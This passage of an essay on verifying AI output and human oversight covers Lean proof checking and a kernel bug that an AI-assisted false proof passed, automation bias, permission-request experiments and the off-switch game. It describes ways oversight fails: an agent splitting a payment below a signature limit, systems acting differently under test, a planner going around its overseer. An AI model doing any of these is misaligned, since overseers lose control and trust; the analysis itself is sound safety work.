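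| L2 | An objective source, such as a known answer or a measurement | The proposed answer is correct | The pump company confirms its account number by phone |
| L3 | A property that a program can always decide | Nothing with that property was missed | A program compares the invoice number with every number in the ledger |
| L4 | A proof system for a whole class of properties | Nothing in that class was missed | A compiler rejects every program that could misuse memory in certain ways |
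| L5 | Any property at all | Nothing was missed anywhere | None, because no such check can exist |

The difference between L2 and L3 is completeness. In one of Yin's mathematics problems, an unknown number could be either 0 or 2, but the model proposed only 2. A program put 2 into the equation and passed the answer because 2 worked. It couldn't detect the missing 0 because it tested only the proposed value. A program that solved the equation and compared the full set of solutions exposed the omission.

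A guarantee at L3 or L4 holds only within a domain that somebody declared in advance, such as polynomial equations up to the fourth degree. Yin argues that questions about the open world, such as who owns a bank account, have no such domain and so can't rise above L2.

The levels rank guarantees, not accuracy. A sound check at the end of a chain is of little use if an earlier component gives it the wrong things to check. On a set of 20 problems, the model alone got all 20 right in each of three runs. With Yin's checking system around it, the same model got 16, 15 and 13. The verifier had passed all 42 of its own tests, but the model split the problems up badly and gave the verifier the wrong parts to check.

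### Whether another model's answer can be an endpoint

Yin requires an L2 source to be independent of whatever produced the work. Yin describes an answer from another language model as "external but not independent" and classes it as L0, the same level as the model's own word.

The evidence mostly supports the claim about independence. Gorbett and colleagues and Kohli both found that models from different families share many errors. A second model can still be useful. In Song's main comparison, GPT-5.4 found 29 of the 94 planted errors that Opus had missed, while relying on Opus's own assurance that it had finished would have caught none of them. Yin could fairly reply that the scale ranks only guarantees, and that finding 29 of 94 errors does not amount to one.

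It also matters where the second model gets its information. If a model phones the pump company to ask about the account, the answer comes from the company. The model might garble it, but the facts don't depend on the model's training. Yin's survey makes some allowance for this. It puts a fact-checking system that gathers evidence through web searches and code interpreters between L1 and L2, although a language model gives the final verdict.

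Taken strictly, Yin's test of independence would also rule out many answer keys written by people, because an ambiguous question can mislead both the person who writes the key and the model that takes the test. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) used three AI systems, built on models from different developers, to audit CLEVER, a benchmark for writing programs that come with proofs of correctness. They found the reference specification arguably wrong in 80 of the benchmark's 161 entries, so the models' answers were a useful check on the supposedly known ones.

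Yin also used language models to test the scale. Four fresh instances, which couldn't see Yin's ratings, agreed well with one another about the level of each check (κ between 0.77 and 0.84, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Each agreed much less with Yin (κ between 0.43 and 0.55). Perhaps Yin applies the rules in an unusual way, or perhaps the models all misread them in the same way. Yin accepts that agreement among the models can't show which explanation is right. No independent human raters have tried the scale yet.

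### How a small program can check a huge proof

Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. This takes so many steps that a computer normally does it. Lean is a widely used program for this, and every proof in Lean has to pass its kernel, the small component that applies the rules.

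Suppose the company wants a proof that the monitor's program never passes a transfer to an account other than the approved one, and an AI writes it. The proof is in effect a long list of steps, each of which must be an axiom or follow from earlier steps by one of a fixed set of rules. The kernel checks each step and rejects the proof if any step fails. The check doesn't depend on who wrote the proof, so a dishonest author gains nothing by being persuasive. A judge in a debate is more vulnerable to persuasion. The critics that Kenton and colleagues trained could win simply by writing at length.

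The author can also put any amount of effort into a proof. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Anthropic reports that a team of its AI agents wrote a Lean proof of it in a little under two weeks, generating about six billion tokens of text. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who are learning Lean, describes an outside attempt to compile the proof's 13 million lines. An ordinary computer ran out of memory, and the job needed a borrowed machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Nobody had to read those lines, because a reader of such a proof has to trust only the statement, the axioms, the checker and the machine that runs it.

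### The statement and the axioms

The kernel checks that a proof establishes its formal statement, but somebody else has to check that the statement means what people think it means. Xena gives a short Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. This slip does little harm, since nobody can prove a false statement, but a slip that makes the statement easier to prove is more dangerous. If the code had required a, b and c to be positive and equal, the theorem would be trivially true, and the kernel would accept a proof of it.

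For Fermat's theorem, a person can rule this out by reading a few lines. Anthropic's team also used a program to confirm that their statement matched the one in Mathlib, Lean's mathematics library, which human experts check carefully. Other statements are far longer. In 2026 the company Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. According to Xena, the statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the best evidence that they are right is that Axiom's system managed to prove the theorem.

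That evidence has some force, because a definition that left a group off the list would make the theorem false, and the proof would fail. But if the theorem is only that every such group is on the list, a definition that included something extra could go unnoticed. Google DeepMind warns that people still need to verify whether the formal statements in *Formal Papers*, its collection of AI-written formalisations, match the originals.

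In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue that mathematical prose is so ambiguous that translating it faithfully into Lean is, in a precise sense, harder than the halting problem. They also show that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, doesn't correspond to the written proof. The theorem still holds if its Lean statement is right, because the kernel checked a complete proof of that statement, but nobody has checked the written argument by machine. Like the undecidability results about towers of supervisors, the hardness result concerns translation in general, so it doesn't prevent a mathematician from settling whether one short statement is faithful.

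An axiom is a proposition that the kernel accepts without proof, so a reader has to know which axioms a proof uses. The proof of Fermat's theorem uses only Lean's three standard axioms. Proofs about real systems often assume more. The Ethereum Foundation listed the assumptions behind a Lean verification of SP1, which produces evidence that a program ran correctly on a type of processor called RISC-V. They include the correctness of Lean's kernel, the procedure that extracted the design into Lean, the translation of the official RISC-V specification, the consistency of memory and the contents of certain lookup tables. Each assumption may well be right, but the kernel's acceptance of the proof doesn't establish that.

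### A false proof that passed two checkers

The Collatz conjecture says that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an incorrect AI-assisted disproof that Lean accepted. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, traces the failure to a missing check in the kernel (de Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*). Within three days another user had reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction, and the Lean team published a fix an hour after that report.

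The false proof had also passed nanoda, a separate checker for Lean proofs that Chris Bailey wrote in another programming language. Nanoda performed the check that the official kernel lacked, but the week-old version in use had an unrelated bug. The proof exploited both bugs by including an expression that the old nanoda accepted in the place that the kernel didn't check. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because its author had copied that part of the design.

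De Moura concludes that independent checkers still work, since fooling two of them took two different bugs, but that users need current versions of both. Lawrence Paulson, who developed the rival system Isabelle, is less impressed. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), he says he knows of no case in which an independent checker caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had passed. The two views are compatible. A second checker makes it much less likely that a false proof is accepted by accident, but it protects less well against an author who searches for a proof that fools both. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI had seen the report of nanoda's bug.

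So far this danger seems mostly potential. In *Riemann con leche* (2026), Joachim Breitner reports that he has not seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless asked to. Even so, he supervised Claude as it wrote a new checker, con-leche, and a proof that con-leche never accepts a contradiction. When an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November 2026, mathematicians used con-leche to check it.

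The checking of the proof about con-leche also has to end somewhere. According to de Moura's *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026), the official kernel checked that proof, which assumes that a version of set theory is consistent. Con-leche in turn rechecks proofs that the official kernel has passed. People can inspect the argument, and the assumption about set theory comes from outside, so the checks do not form a closed loop. Gödel's theorem makes some such assumption unavoidable.

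### Trusting the tools that build the checker

A proof about con-leche's program covers the code that people can read, but the computer runs machine code that a compiler produced from it. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, explained in his 1984 Turing Award lecture that a corrupted compiler could insert a hidden function into other programs and insert the corruption into every new copy of itself. The compiler's source code could then be clean, so reading it would not reveal the problem. Thompson concluded that nobody can fully trust code they didn't write entirely themselves.

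Inspecting the source more often is no help, because the corruption isn't there. David A. Wheeler's reply, developed in the 2000s, was to bring in a second compiler that different people had made:

1. Compile the suspect compiler's clean source code with the second compiler. The result should behave as the source code says, although its machine code will look different, because the second compiler generates code in its own way.
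2. Use that result to compile the same source code again. The suspect compiler's own source code now determines what the machine code looks like.
3. Have the suspect compiler compile its source code as well, and compare the two outputs bit by bit.

If the procedure always gives the same output for the same input, and the suspect compiler is sound, the two files should be identical. A match is strong evidence that the machine code corresponds to the source code. The second compiler may be slow, old or buggy, as long as it can compile the source correctly and doesn't contain the same corruption. So Wheeler's method requires the compilers to be independent for only one kind of error, which is much easier to achieve than independence in general. A match doesn't show whether the source code itself is free of malicious code. It would also prove little if the two compilers had a common ancestor,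 or if both ran on an operating system that tampered with the comparison.

Lean's developers use a related idea. With AI help, Breitner translated the checker con-leche into Rust and proved that the translation, con-ron, follows the same algorithm. De Moura argues that a bug in Lean's compiler is very unlikely to be in Rust's compiler too, so a proof that passes both checkers has good protection against such bugs. A mistake in the algorithm could still affect both checkers, because they share it. If both run on the same computer, they also share its chip, but anyone who doubts the chip can repeat the check on a different one.

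### 722 mathematics manuscripts

Two releases from October 2026 test how much of this applies to work that AI produces in bulk. On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 mathematics problems, and it withdrew three the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) attributes the withdrawals to a sign error that invalidated the argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on.

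About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code. Xena reports that the three withdrawn ones had none.

The withdrawals are weak evidence for the value of the code, because all three go back to a single error, which would fall among the manuscripts without code about 55% of the time if errors were spread evenly over the collection. A better reason to value the code is that a kernel doesn't accept a step with the wrong sign, so the error couldn't have survived a Lean proof of the same result. The two later manuscripts couldn't have built on the error in Lean either, because a Lean proof that uses an earlier result needs a valid proof of that result too.

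However, the code attached to a manuscript may not prove its main theorem. Xena counts 290 theorems with Lean code, and in about 38 of these cases the code doesn't state the manuscript's main theorem. One manuscript proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered more, but a reader who sees "checked in Lean" next to the title could easily assume that it proves the conjecture. As of November, nobody had systematically compared the Lean statements with the manuscripts or compiled all the code, although Xena reports no reason to expect failures.

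### Security proofs for 123 libraries

The other release, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), reports that Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries in a collaboration with the company Theorem. The proofs run to 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026).

The libraries already had fuzz tests, which feed a program large numbers of generated inputs and watch for crashes. A clean run doesn't show that no crash is possible. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, says the project automatically converted these tests into formal specifications. Claude then proved that no input of up to 64 megabytes would make the tested program fail. This moves the check from L2 to L3 on Yin's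 scale. Claude also found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed and prepared fixes for them. One of these bugs let the widely used library libexpat write past the end of its memory.

The tests existed before the project, so Claude wrote the proofs but didn't choose the specification they had to meet. Relying on those tests also makes the specification narrow. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes the proved property as a normal exit, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. An accounting library could satisfy it and still add up an invoice wrongly. For one compression program, Claude proved the stronger claim that the program follows its published standard, but many libraries have no such standard.

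The proofs are about compiled machine code instead of source code. If a compiler had introduced a memory error, the proof would have failed, so readers don't have to trust the compiler for this property, but they do have to trust a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and of Linux. On another type of processor, the same library has different machine code, which the proof doesn't cover. A proof of a repaired version also doesn't protect anyone who still uses the old one.

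### Running it, weighing it

No proof can establish that the pump company delivered eight pumps. For that, somebody has to look.

People usually check software by running it. A run establishes what the program did with a particular input on a particular machine, but not what it would do with other inputs, and people often try only a few. Yin notes that most problems in HumanEval, a popular set of coding exercises, come with only three to five tests. In one of Yin's experiments, a type checker, which looks for operations on the wrong kind of data, caught an error in a program that passed its tests.

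Yin also separates three things that a record can certify. At the company, the finance officer's signature shows that somebody authorised the payment, and the bank's statement shows that the money left the account. Neither shows the third thing, that the company owed the money. A check on one of these is independent evidence only for that one, and only if the evidence doesn't pass through the component being checked. If the planner downloads the bank statement and summarises it for the auditor, the auditor is still relying on the planner.

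Physical readings are further from the models' control. A scale at the warehouse can show that a crate weighs 640 kilograms, about right for eight pumps. Anyone who doubts the scale can test it against a reference weight, then test the reference weight against a national standard, and so on. Yin cites such calibration chains as an example of a regress that ends properly, because the last link is the definition of the unit, and a definition can't be mistaken in the way a measurement can. But the definition establishes only what a kilogram is. The scale may have drifted since its last test, and the crate may contain bricks instead of pumps. If the warehouse software copies the weight from the delivery note when the scale is offline, the recorded weight is not a measurement.

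Repeated measurement can quantify a system's safety, within limits that are easy to calculate. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without needing help, which suggests that it probably fails less than once per million miles. However, a car that fails once per million miles on average has a 37% chance of covering a million without a failure, so 95% confidence would take about three million failure-free miles. The inference also assumes that road conditions stay the same, and Dalrymple and colleagues point out that other drivers may become more aggressive around such cars once they are used to them.

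Even a crude check can be useful if it rests on facts that the model doesn't supply. Yin had a language model diagnose fictional patients and wrote a simple rule that flagged confident diagnoses made without enough information, such as laboratory results. After some calibration, the rule raised no false alarms and caught all three overconfident diagnoses, including one that a human reviewer had marked as correct. Three cases are far too few to estimate an error rate.

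### Answers kept from the system

Besides testing its auditors on past forgeries, the company could add invoices it knows are forged to the ordinary queue and count how many the auditors approve. The count would not show how well they detect types of forgery that nobody thought to include.

The test works only while the answers stay hidden. If the planted invoices are in a model's training data, or all come from the same made-up supplier, a good score may show only that the model recognises them. *LiveLeanTriathlon*, a set of theorems for testing AI provers, is published without its proofs so that models can't learn them. A prover that had memorised a proof would still produce a valid one, and the kernel would rightly accept it, but this wouldn't show that the prover can find proofs of theorems it hasn't seen.

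A test can also lose its independence when somebody writes the answers for it. If the company asks the auditor's own model to invent the forgeries, it will tend to get kinds the model already knows. People have blind spots too, and the wrong reference specifications in CLEVER suggest that answer keys also need auditing. Forgeries discovered through a real supplier's complaint are better test material because neither the model nor the company chose them.

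### A proof about a model of the world

Guaranteed Safe AI, the design with a world model, a specification and a verifier, is meant to extend proof to what an AI does in the world. The verifier's proof holds relative to the model and the specification, so even a perfect proof leaves two claims to check: that the model describes the world well enough, and that the specification describes what people want. On Yin's scale, the proof might reach L3 or L4, but the claim that the model fits the world is empirical and can't rise above L2.

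The library proofs give some idea of the size of this gap. They needed a model of a processor, which engineers design to follow a written specification. Even there, one assumption behind the SP1 verification is that the specification was translated correctly into Lean. No official specification describes how clerks, suppliers and fraudsters behave.

Dalrymple and colleagues have several answers. One is to make the world model deliberately too broad, so it allows for more than could really happen. The modellers could treat every account number that changed in the past year as possibly fraudulent, without knowing which changes are fraudulent or how the fraudsters work. The system would then wrongly reject more payments, and a broad enough model would stop nearly all of them. Somebody must also have thought of fraudulent account changes as a category.

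They also suggest using several specifications, or a probability distribution over specifications, in case one is wrong. This helps in the same way as a second checker and has the same weakness. If every version requires a payment to match the supplier file and none requires that the company owe the money, the forged invoice satisfies them all. They propose deciding the acceptable risk through collective deliberation, but this doesn't make the world model any more accurate.

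Dalrymple and colleagues' best argument is that testing also depends on assumptions about the world, while an explicit world model at least lets other people read and criticise those assumptions. Testing chiefly assumes that the system will meet the same sort of conditions in use as in the tests, and a system that can recognise a test may behave differently during it. They compare this with the history of bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, while better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

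The comparison is fair for the physical parts of a system. It is less convincing for the parts that involve people, because people, unlike steel, can change their behaviour in response to a published model of it. A fraudster who learns how the company models fraud will try something else.

Yin objects more generally that a formal guarantee never shows that somebody encoded the right property, and that checking this requires a separate outside reference. Bastounis and colleagues' argument about ambiguous prose supports this objection. They discuss mathematics, where authors try hard to be exact, whereas a phrase such as "no unacceptable harm" leaves far more to the judgment of whoever translates it into a formal property.

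The proofs are still useful, and the gap is much smaller for some claims than for others. To prove that the monitor never passes a transfer to the wrong account, the company needs a model of one program and the computer it runs on. To prove that it pays only what it owes, the company needs a model of its suppliers and staff, measurements to test that model, and a definition of what it owes. If the pumps arrive three weeks late and one of them leaks, no instrument can determine whether the full €18,400 is due, so a person with the authority to decide has to write the answer into the specification.

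## The human veto as final authority and as final check

If the finance officer decides that the company will pay the full €18,400 for the late pumps despite the leak, that settles the matter, because the question was what the company is willing to pay and the officer decides that. The officer can also decide that account 4471 belongs to the pump company. Nobody in the company may overrule that decision either, and the money will be sent, but the account still belongs to whoever opened it.

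A human veto is the final authority in a chain of checks when nobody may overrule the person who holds it. The chain ends in verification only if that person also has evidence that would probably look different if the claim being checked were false. Li and colleagues similarly distinguish between clarifying the goal somebody already has for an AI system, which takes information, and setting or changing that goal, which takes authority that comes from an institution's rules.

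Suppose the officer reads the auditor's and the monitor's logs and approves the forged invoice. A trainee then phones the pump company on the number in an old paper contract and learns that the company never changed banks. The trainee has done the verification but can't stop the payment, while the officer who can stop it has seen no reason to. An organisation chart shows only the officer's power, so a company can easily believe that its checking ends in verification when it ends only in the officer's authority.

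Outsiders can make the same mistake. Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, cites research finding that people initially trusted an AI system more if they heard that a human was in the loop. If that human's oversight doesn't work, the extra trust is misplaced.

### Approval, interruption and shutdown

The officer could approve each payment in advance, interrupt the agent while it works, or shut the whole system down. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls the first role "in the loop" and the second "on the loop", where a person monitors the system and steps in when exceptions arise.

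Approval can leave the officer little time to check an invoice, though it seems to give them the most time because nothing happens until they answer. If the company receives 400 invoices in a seven-hour day, the officer has about a minute for each, which is too short for a phone call. The request may also leave out what matters. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed to judge an action may not be in the action. Suppose the agent splits the €18,400 into two payments of €9,200. Each is below the €10,000 limit for a second signature, and neither request shows that the two together exceed it.

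Interruption requires fewer decisions, but the officer has to notice the problem in time. In an experiment in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people supervised an agent as it used websites, with its written plan on one side of the screen and its actions on the other. Eight participants described switching between the two, and they often missed actions because the screen changed so quickly. Interrupting a run can also leave records inconsistent, such as a ledger that lists an invoice as paid when the bank has sent no money.

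To shut the system down, the officer only needs to know that it has become unreliable, not which payment is wrong. But a shutdown does much more harm than blocking one payment, because honest suppliers also go unpaid. An officer who has no other way to pay them may hesitate even with good evidence. The shutdown must also stop transfers already waiting at the bank.

| Form of veto | Evidence from outside the record | Time | Competence | Working power to stop |
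|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before each action | About this payment, such as the supplier's confirmation | Enough for every case | Knowing what the company owes and how fraud works | The agent can't pay without approval |
| Interruption during a run | About what the agent is doing now, such as the bank's own list of transfers | Enough to react before the money leaves | Recognising a bad sequence of actions | The run stops in a safe state, with unfinished work marked |
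| Shutdown | About the system's reliability, such as complaints from unpaid suppliers | Enough to act before losses accumulate | Judging when the risk outweighs the cost, and paying by hand | The stop covers every copy of the agent and every queued transfer |

Li and colleagues warn that operators without adequate evidence, time and powers can become "moral crumple zones", the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish's term for people who take the blame when an automated system fails.

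### How well people catch a system's mistakes

Bainbridge (1983) described the underlying problem in earlier automated systems. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator with the rest, which may be an arbitrary collection of tasks. The operator must also monitor the system and take over when it fails. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) adds that a company often installs automation because it does the job more reliably than the operator, and then asks the operator to monitor it.

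Monitoring takes skill, and people keep a skill by using it. An officer who has entered and matched invoices for ten years will probably notice an odd one, but a successor who has only ever approved the agent's proposals may not. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion piece, argues that better AI can therefore weaken oversight. It recommends regular practice without the system, just as pilots practice flying without the autopilot. It also notes that a law can guarantee that people are able to intervene, but not that they can tell when to do so.

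The broadest critique is *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021), which surveys 41 policy documents that prescribe or recommend such oversight, 23 of them passed or proposed laws. The policies depend on people spotting and correcting an algorithm's mistakes, but Green concludes that the vast majority of research suggests people can't do so reliably. The policies may then do harm, because they make a flawed algorithm look acceptable and let agencies and vendors shift the blame to the official overseeing it. Green wrote mainly about settings such as courts, policing and welfare, where an official often has no quick way to find out the right answer. The critique applies with less force to a finance officer who phones the supplier to find out.

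More recent experiments show more clearly which mistakes people catch. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people to check figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables from company reports. Each figure was labelled "according to the AI", although the researchers had chosen the figures and planted the errors. Participants caught 82% of slips such as swapped digits, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of the errors they had to find by applying the rules for what counts as a valid figure, even though the rules were on the screen.

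The forged invoice is closer to the last kind of error because its numbers all match. An officer who looks only for mismatches is repeating the monitor's check more slowly.

A bonus for the most accurate participants made no clear difference in Beck and colleagues' experiment. People with a more favourable view of AI accepted more wrong figures. Participants who had to supply the right value after rejecting a wrong one made fewer corrections, but they also rejected fewer correct figures. Every participant saw a suggested figure, so the experiment can't separate mistakes caused by trusting the AI from those caused by the difficulty of the tables. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that the size of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output, seems to vary with the task, the interface and who is accountable.

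### Permission requests for coding agents

Many coding agents ask permission before they run a command, so they are a useful test of approval before each action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of these requests. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave a figure of 93%. A careful reviewer would also approve nearly everything if nearly every command were safe, so a high approval rate isn't in itself evidence of carelessness.

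The newer post describes a more informative experiment, in which Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers to work on a coding task. Partway through, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) stopped it. About 17% of those who saw it early in a session stopped it, compared with about 5% of those who had already answered 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

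In this experiment, the testers rarely caught the commands that the classifier missed. They stopped only 6 of the 116 commands it let through (5%), compared with 137 of the 937 it blocked (15%). Adding every tester's veto to the classifier would have raised the number of commands stopped from 937 to 943.

The 13.6% may not be typical. Anthropic had an interest in the result because it was making the classifier the default in its own product at the time. The testers weren't working on their own code and had nothing to lose, and people protecting their own files would probably read more carefully. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

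*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) suggests why these requests fail. It examined 290 reports about agents and users' files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31, the request showed a command without its effect on the files. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains, and the user can learn almost nothing from the request about what that code will do.

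People may not read an agent's reasoning even if it is shown to them. Several of the software practitioners interviewed in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) skip it or give up on it because it takes too much time or attention. A company also can't rely on reviewers to report their own lapses in attention. A preliminary study of 12 people in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found that users often didn't notice when their oversight lapsed.

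### When human review improves results

A human veto can still be useful. Users of Claude Code reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of those users may have changed their minds rather than found a mistake in the plan, but the rejections suggest that people do engage when asked what the agent should do. If so, the officer would probably do better to review a rule such as "pay changed accounts only after a phone call" than to review 400 separate payments.

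In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, human supervision also helped against websites designed to manipulate their users. In 14 of 16 tasks, participants were less likely to fall for the manipulation when they supervised the agent. They often ended the task when the agent did something unexpected, which avoided false acceptances but left the task undone.

The same tradeoff affects a more ambitious experiment by Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*. They had a system built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 carry out complete social science studies. In the full design, ordinary code handled the data and the statistics, while a human had to approve the research question, the method for identifying causes, and publication. Critical failures fell from 72% of runs to 16%. Since the design changed two things at once, Zhu and colleagues ran a smaller experiment to separate them:

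| Data processing | Failures without human approval | Failures with human approval |
|---|---|---|
| By fixed code | 35% | 20% |
| By code the model writes | 70% | 45% |

With 20 runs in each cell, either of the two improvements could be due to chance, although both are in the same direction. A run that the human refused to publish didn't count as a failure. This is a sensible way to measure whether bad research gets published, but a person who refused everything would have a failure rate of zero. The full design also produced more feasible and internally consistent studies, so refusals alone don't explain its advantage. However, that comparison includes the effect of the fixed code.

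One case shows what a person needs to use a veto well. The system had estimated the effect of a Chinese health insurance scheme by comparing people it covered with people it didn't. This method works only if the two groups were following similar trends before the scheme began, and a standard statistical test showed that they weren't. The system's early drafts understated the problem, but the human researcher refused to approve the study. The researcher had a test result that didn't depend on the language model's opinion, the expertise to understand it, and the power to stop publication.

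Li and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, across many kinds of task, in which people working with AI did better than people alone but, on average, worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Adding a person can therefore help a weak system a lot but may make a strong system's results worse, because the person sometimes changes right answers to wrong ones. The damage is limited if the person can only veto, since someone who wrongly stops a payment, for example, can't send it to somebody else instead.

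### How far apart to place the checks

If an officer can't check every step, they need to decide how many steps the agent may take between checks. Li and colleagues propose a formula. Suppose each step is right with probability at least p, provided that all the steps before it were right. The probability that L steps in a row are all right is then at least pᴸ. If the company wants this to be at least τ, it needs pᴸ ≥ τ. Taking logarithms gives L ln p ≥ ln τ, and dividing by ln p, which is negative, reverses the inequality. The largest whole number of steps is

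L* = floor(ln τ / ln p),

where "floor" means rounding down. For p = 0.95 and τ = 0.5, the ratio is −0.693/−0.0513 = 13.5, so the agent may take 13 steps. The probability that all 13 are right is at least 51%, and a fourteenth step would lower this bound to 49%. If the company demands τ = 0.9 instead, the limit falls to two steps. If the agent improves to p = 0.99 and τ stays at 0.5, it rises to 68.

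The formula doesn't require errors to be independent, because p already takes the earlier steps as given. It does make other assumptions:

- The company has defined a step, and p includes any correction the agent makes within it.
- Each stretch starts from a correct state.
- The bound p holds in every situation the company wants the guarantee to cover. A 95% average isn't enough if some invoices are much harder than others.

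The last assumption fails for the forged invoice. Once the fraudster has changed the supplier file, the step for confirming the account gives the wrong result every time, however well the agent does on other invoices.

A τ of 0.5 applies before anyone corrects the work, so the final result can be much more reliable. Li and colleagues use q for the probability that a checkpoint catches and repairs an existing error, and they assume that a checkpoint never spoils correct work. With q = 0.99, a stretch of 13 steps ends correctly with probability at least 0.513 + 0.487 × 0.99 = 99.5%. A task of 100 steps has eight checkpoints, and the probability that all eight stretches end correctly is at least 0.995⁸, or about 96%.

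That 99% is far higher than the rate most of the human reviewers in these experiments achieved. With q = 0.9, the guarantee for 100 steps falls to 67%. With q = 0.136, the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers stopped, it falls to about 1%, and checking every two steps instead of every thirteen would leave it at about 1%. The testers faced a different task, and these are lower bounds, so the agent might do much better. Still, L* doesn't depend on q, so a company could follow the formula exactly and have almost no protection. The company needs to measure how often its officer catches real errors before relying on any schedule.

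The formula also leaves out how much harm a mistake would do. Li and colleagues therefore recommend a check before any serious irreversible action, wherever it falls in the count of steps, and automatic safeguards where events move too fast for people. For the payment agent, the officer's check should come before the bank sends the money, even if that is only the third step.

### Why a system might leave its off switch alone

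A veto must also remain usable, and a capable system might be able to block it. The off-switch game, a mathematical model that Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues published in 2017, examines when a system does better by leaving a person able to switch it off.

Let U be the value to the person of an action the system could take. The system doesn't know U, but it can estimate how likely each value is. It has three options:

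- If it acts at once, the expected value is the average of U.
- If it switches itself off, the value is 0.
- If it waits for the person's decision, the expected value is the average of max(U, 0), provided that the person allows the action exactly when U is positive.

Since max(U, 0) is never less than U or 0, waiting is always at least as good as the other two options. It is strictly better if the system thinks U could be either positive or negative.

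Suppose the planner estimates a 70% chance that an invoice is genuine. Paying it is worth 10 if genuine and −10 if forged. Paying at once is therefore worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4 on average. Waiting for an officer who always judges correctly is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7, because the officer stops every forgery. This gives the planner a reason to leave the veto in place. If the planner were certain that the invoice was genuine, it would estimate both options at 10 and no longer have that reason, even if the invoice were forged.

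The result also depends on the officer's judgment. If the officer is right with probability r, whether or not the invoice is genuine, waiting is worth 7r − 3(1 − r) = 10r − 3. This is more than 4, the value of paying without asking, only if r is above 70%. When the stakes are equal, as they are here, the officer must be right more often than the planner would be if it paid without asking. A planner that is 99% confident gains nothing by waiting for an officer who is right 95% of the time. If the officer approves everything, waiting is also worth 4.

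The gain comes entirely from information that the officer has and the planner lacks. If both know only the record, the officer's best choice is to approve payments that the record suggests are worthwhile on average, and the planner could have worked that out itself. If the planner knows more, the incentive can reverse. Suppose the pump company has confirmed a new account to the planner, but the officer can't see the confirmation and blocks every changed account. A planner designed purely to serve the company would do better by going around the officer. Showing the officer the confirmation would remove the conflict if the officer could verify it.

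The game also assumes that waiting lowers the payoff only slightly, since a delay that lowers it by more than 3 would outweigh the planner's gain in the first example. It further assumes that the planner values exactly what the company values. If training has given the planner some other goal, its uncertainty about the company's wishes gives it no reason to wait. A system would accept a veto under the game's conditions, but the game doesn't show that any existing model meets them, so a company still needs a switch that works without the system's cooperation.

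### What Article 14 requires

The EU's AI Act makes some of these conditions law for high-risk systems. Article 14 requires that overseers be able to override and stop the system, understand its capacities and limitations, monitor its operation and interpret its output correctly. They must also remain aware of the tendency of "automatically relying or over-relying" on that output, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* quotes the final text. The provider must build oversight measures into the system or identify measures for the organisation that uses it. That organisation must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

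The list therefore covers competence and the power to stop well, but it doesn't include time or evidence from a source other than the system. An overseer who understands a system perfectly but sees only its output would seem to meet every item, though one can argue that this falls short of the "effective" oversight the article requires.

Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. Nobody may act on an identification unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can exempt law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where they consider the rule disproportionate, and these are some of the most consequential uses.

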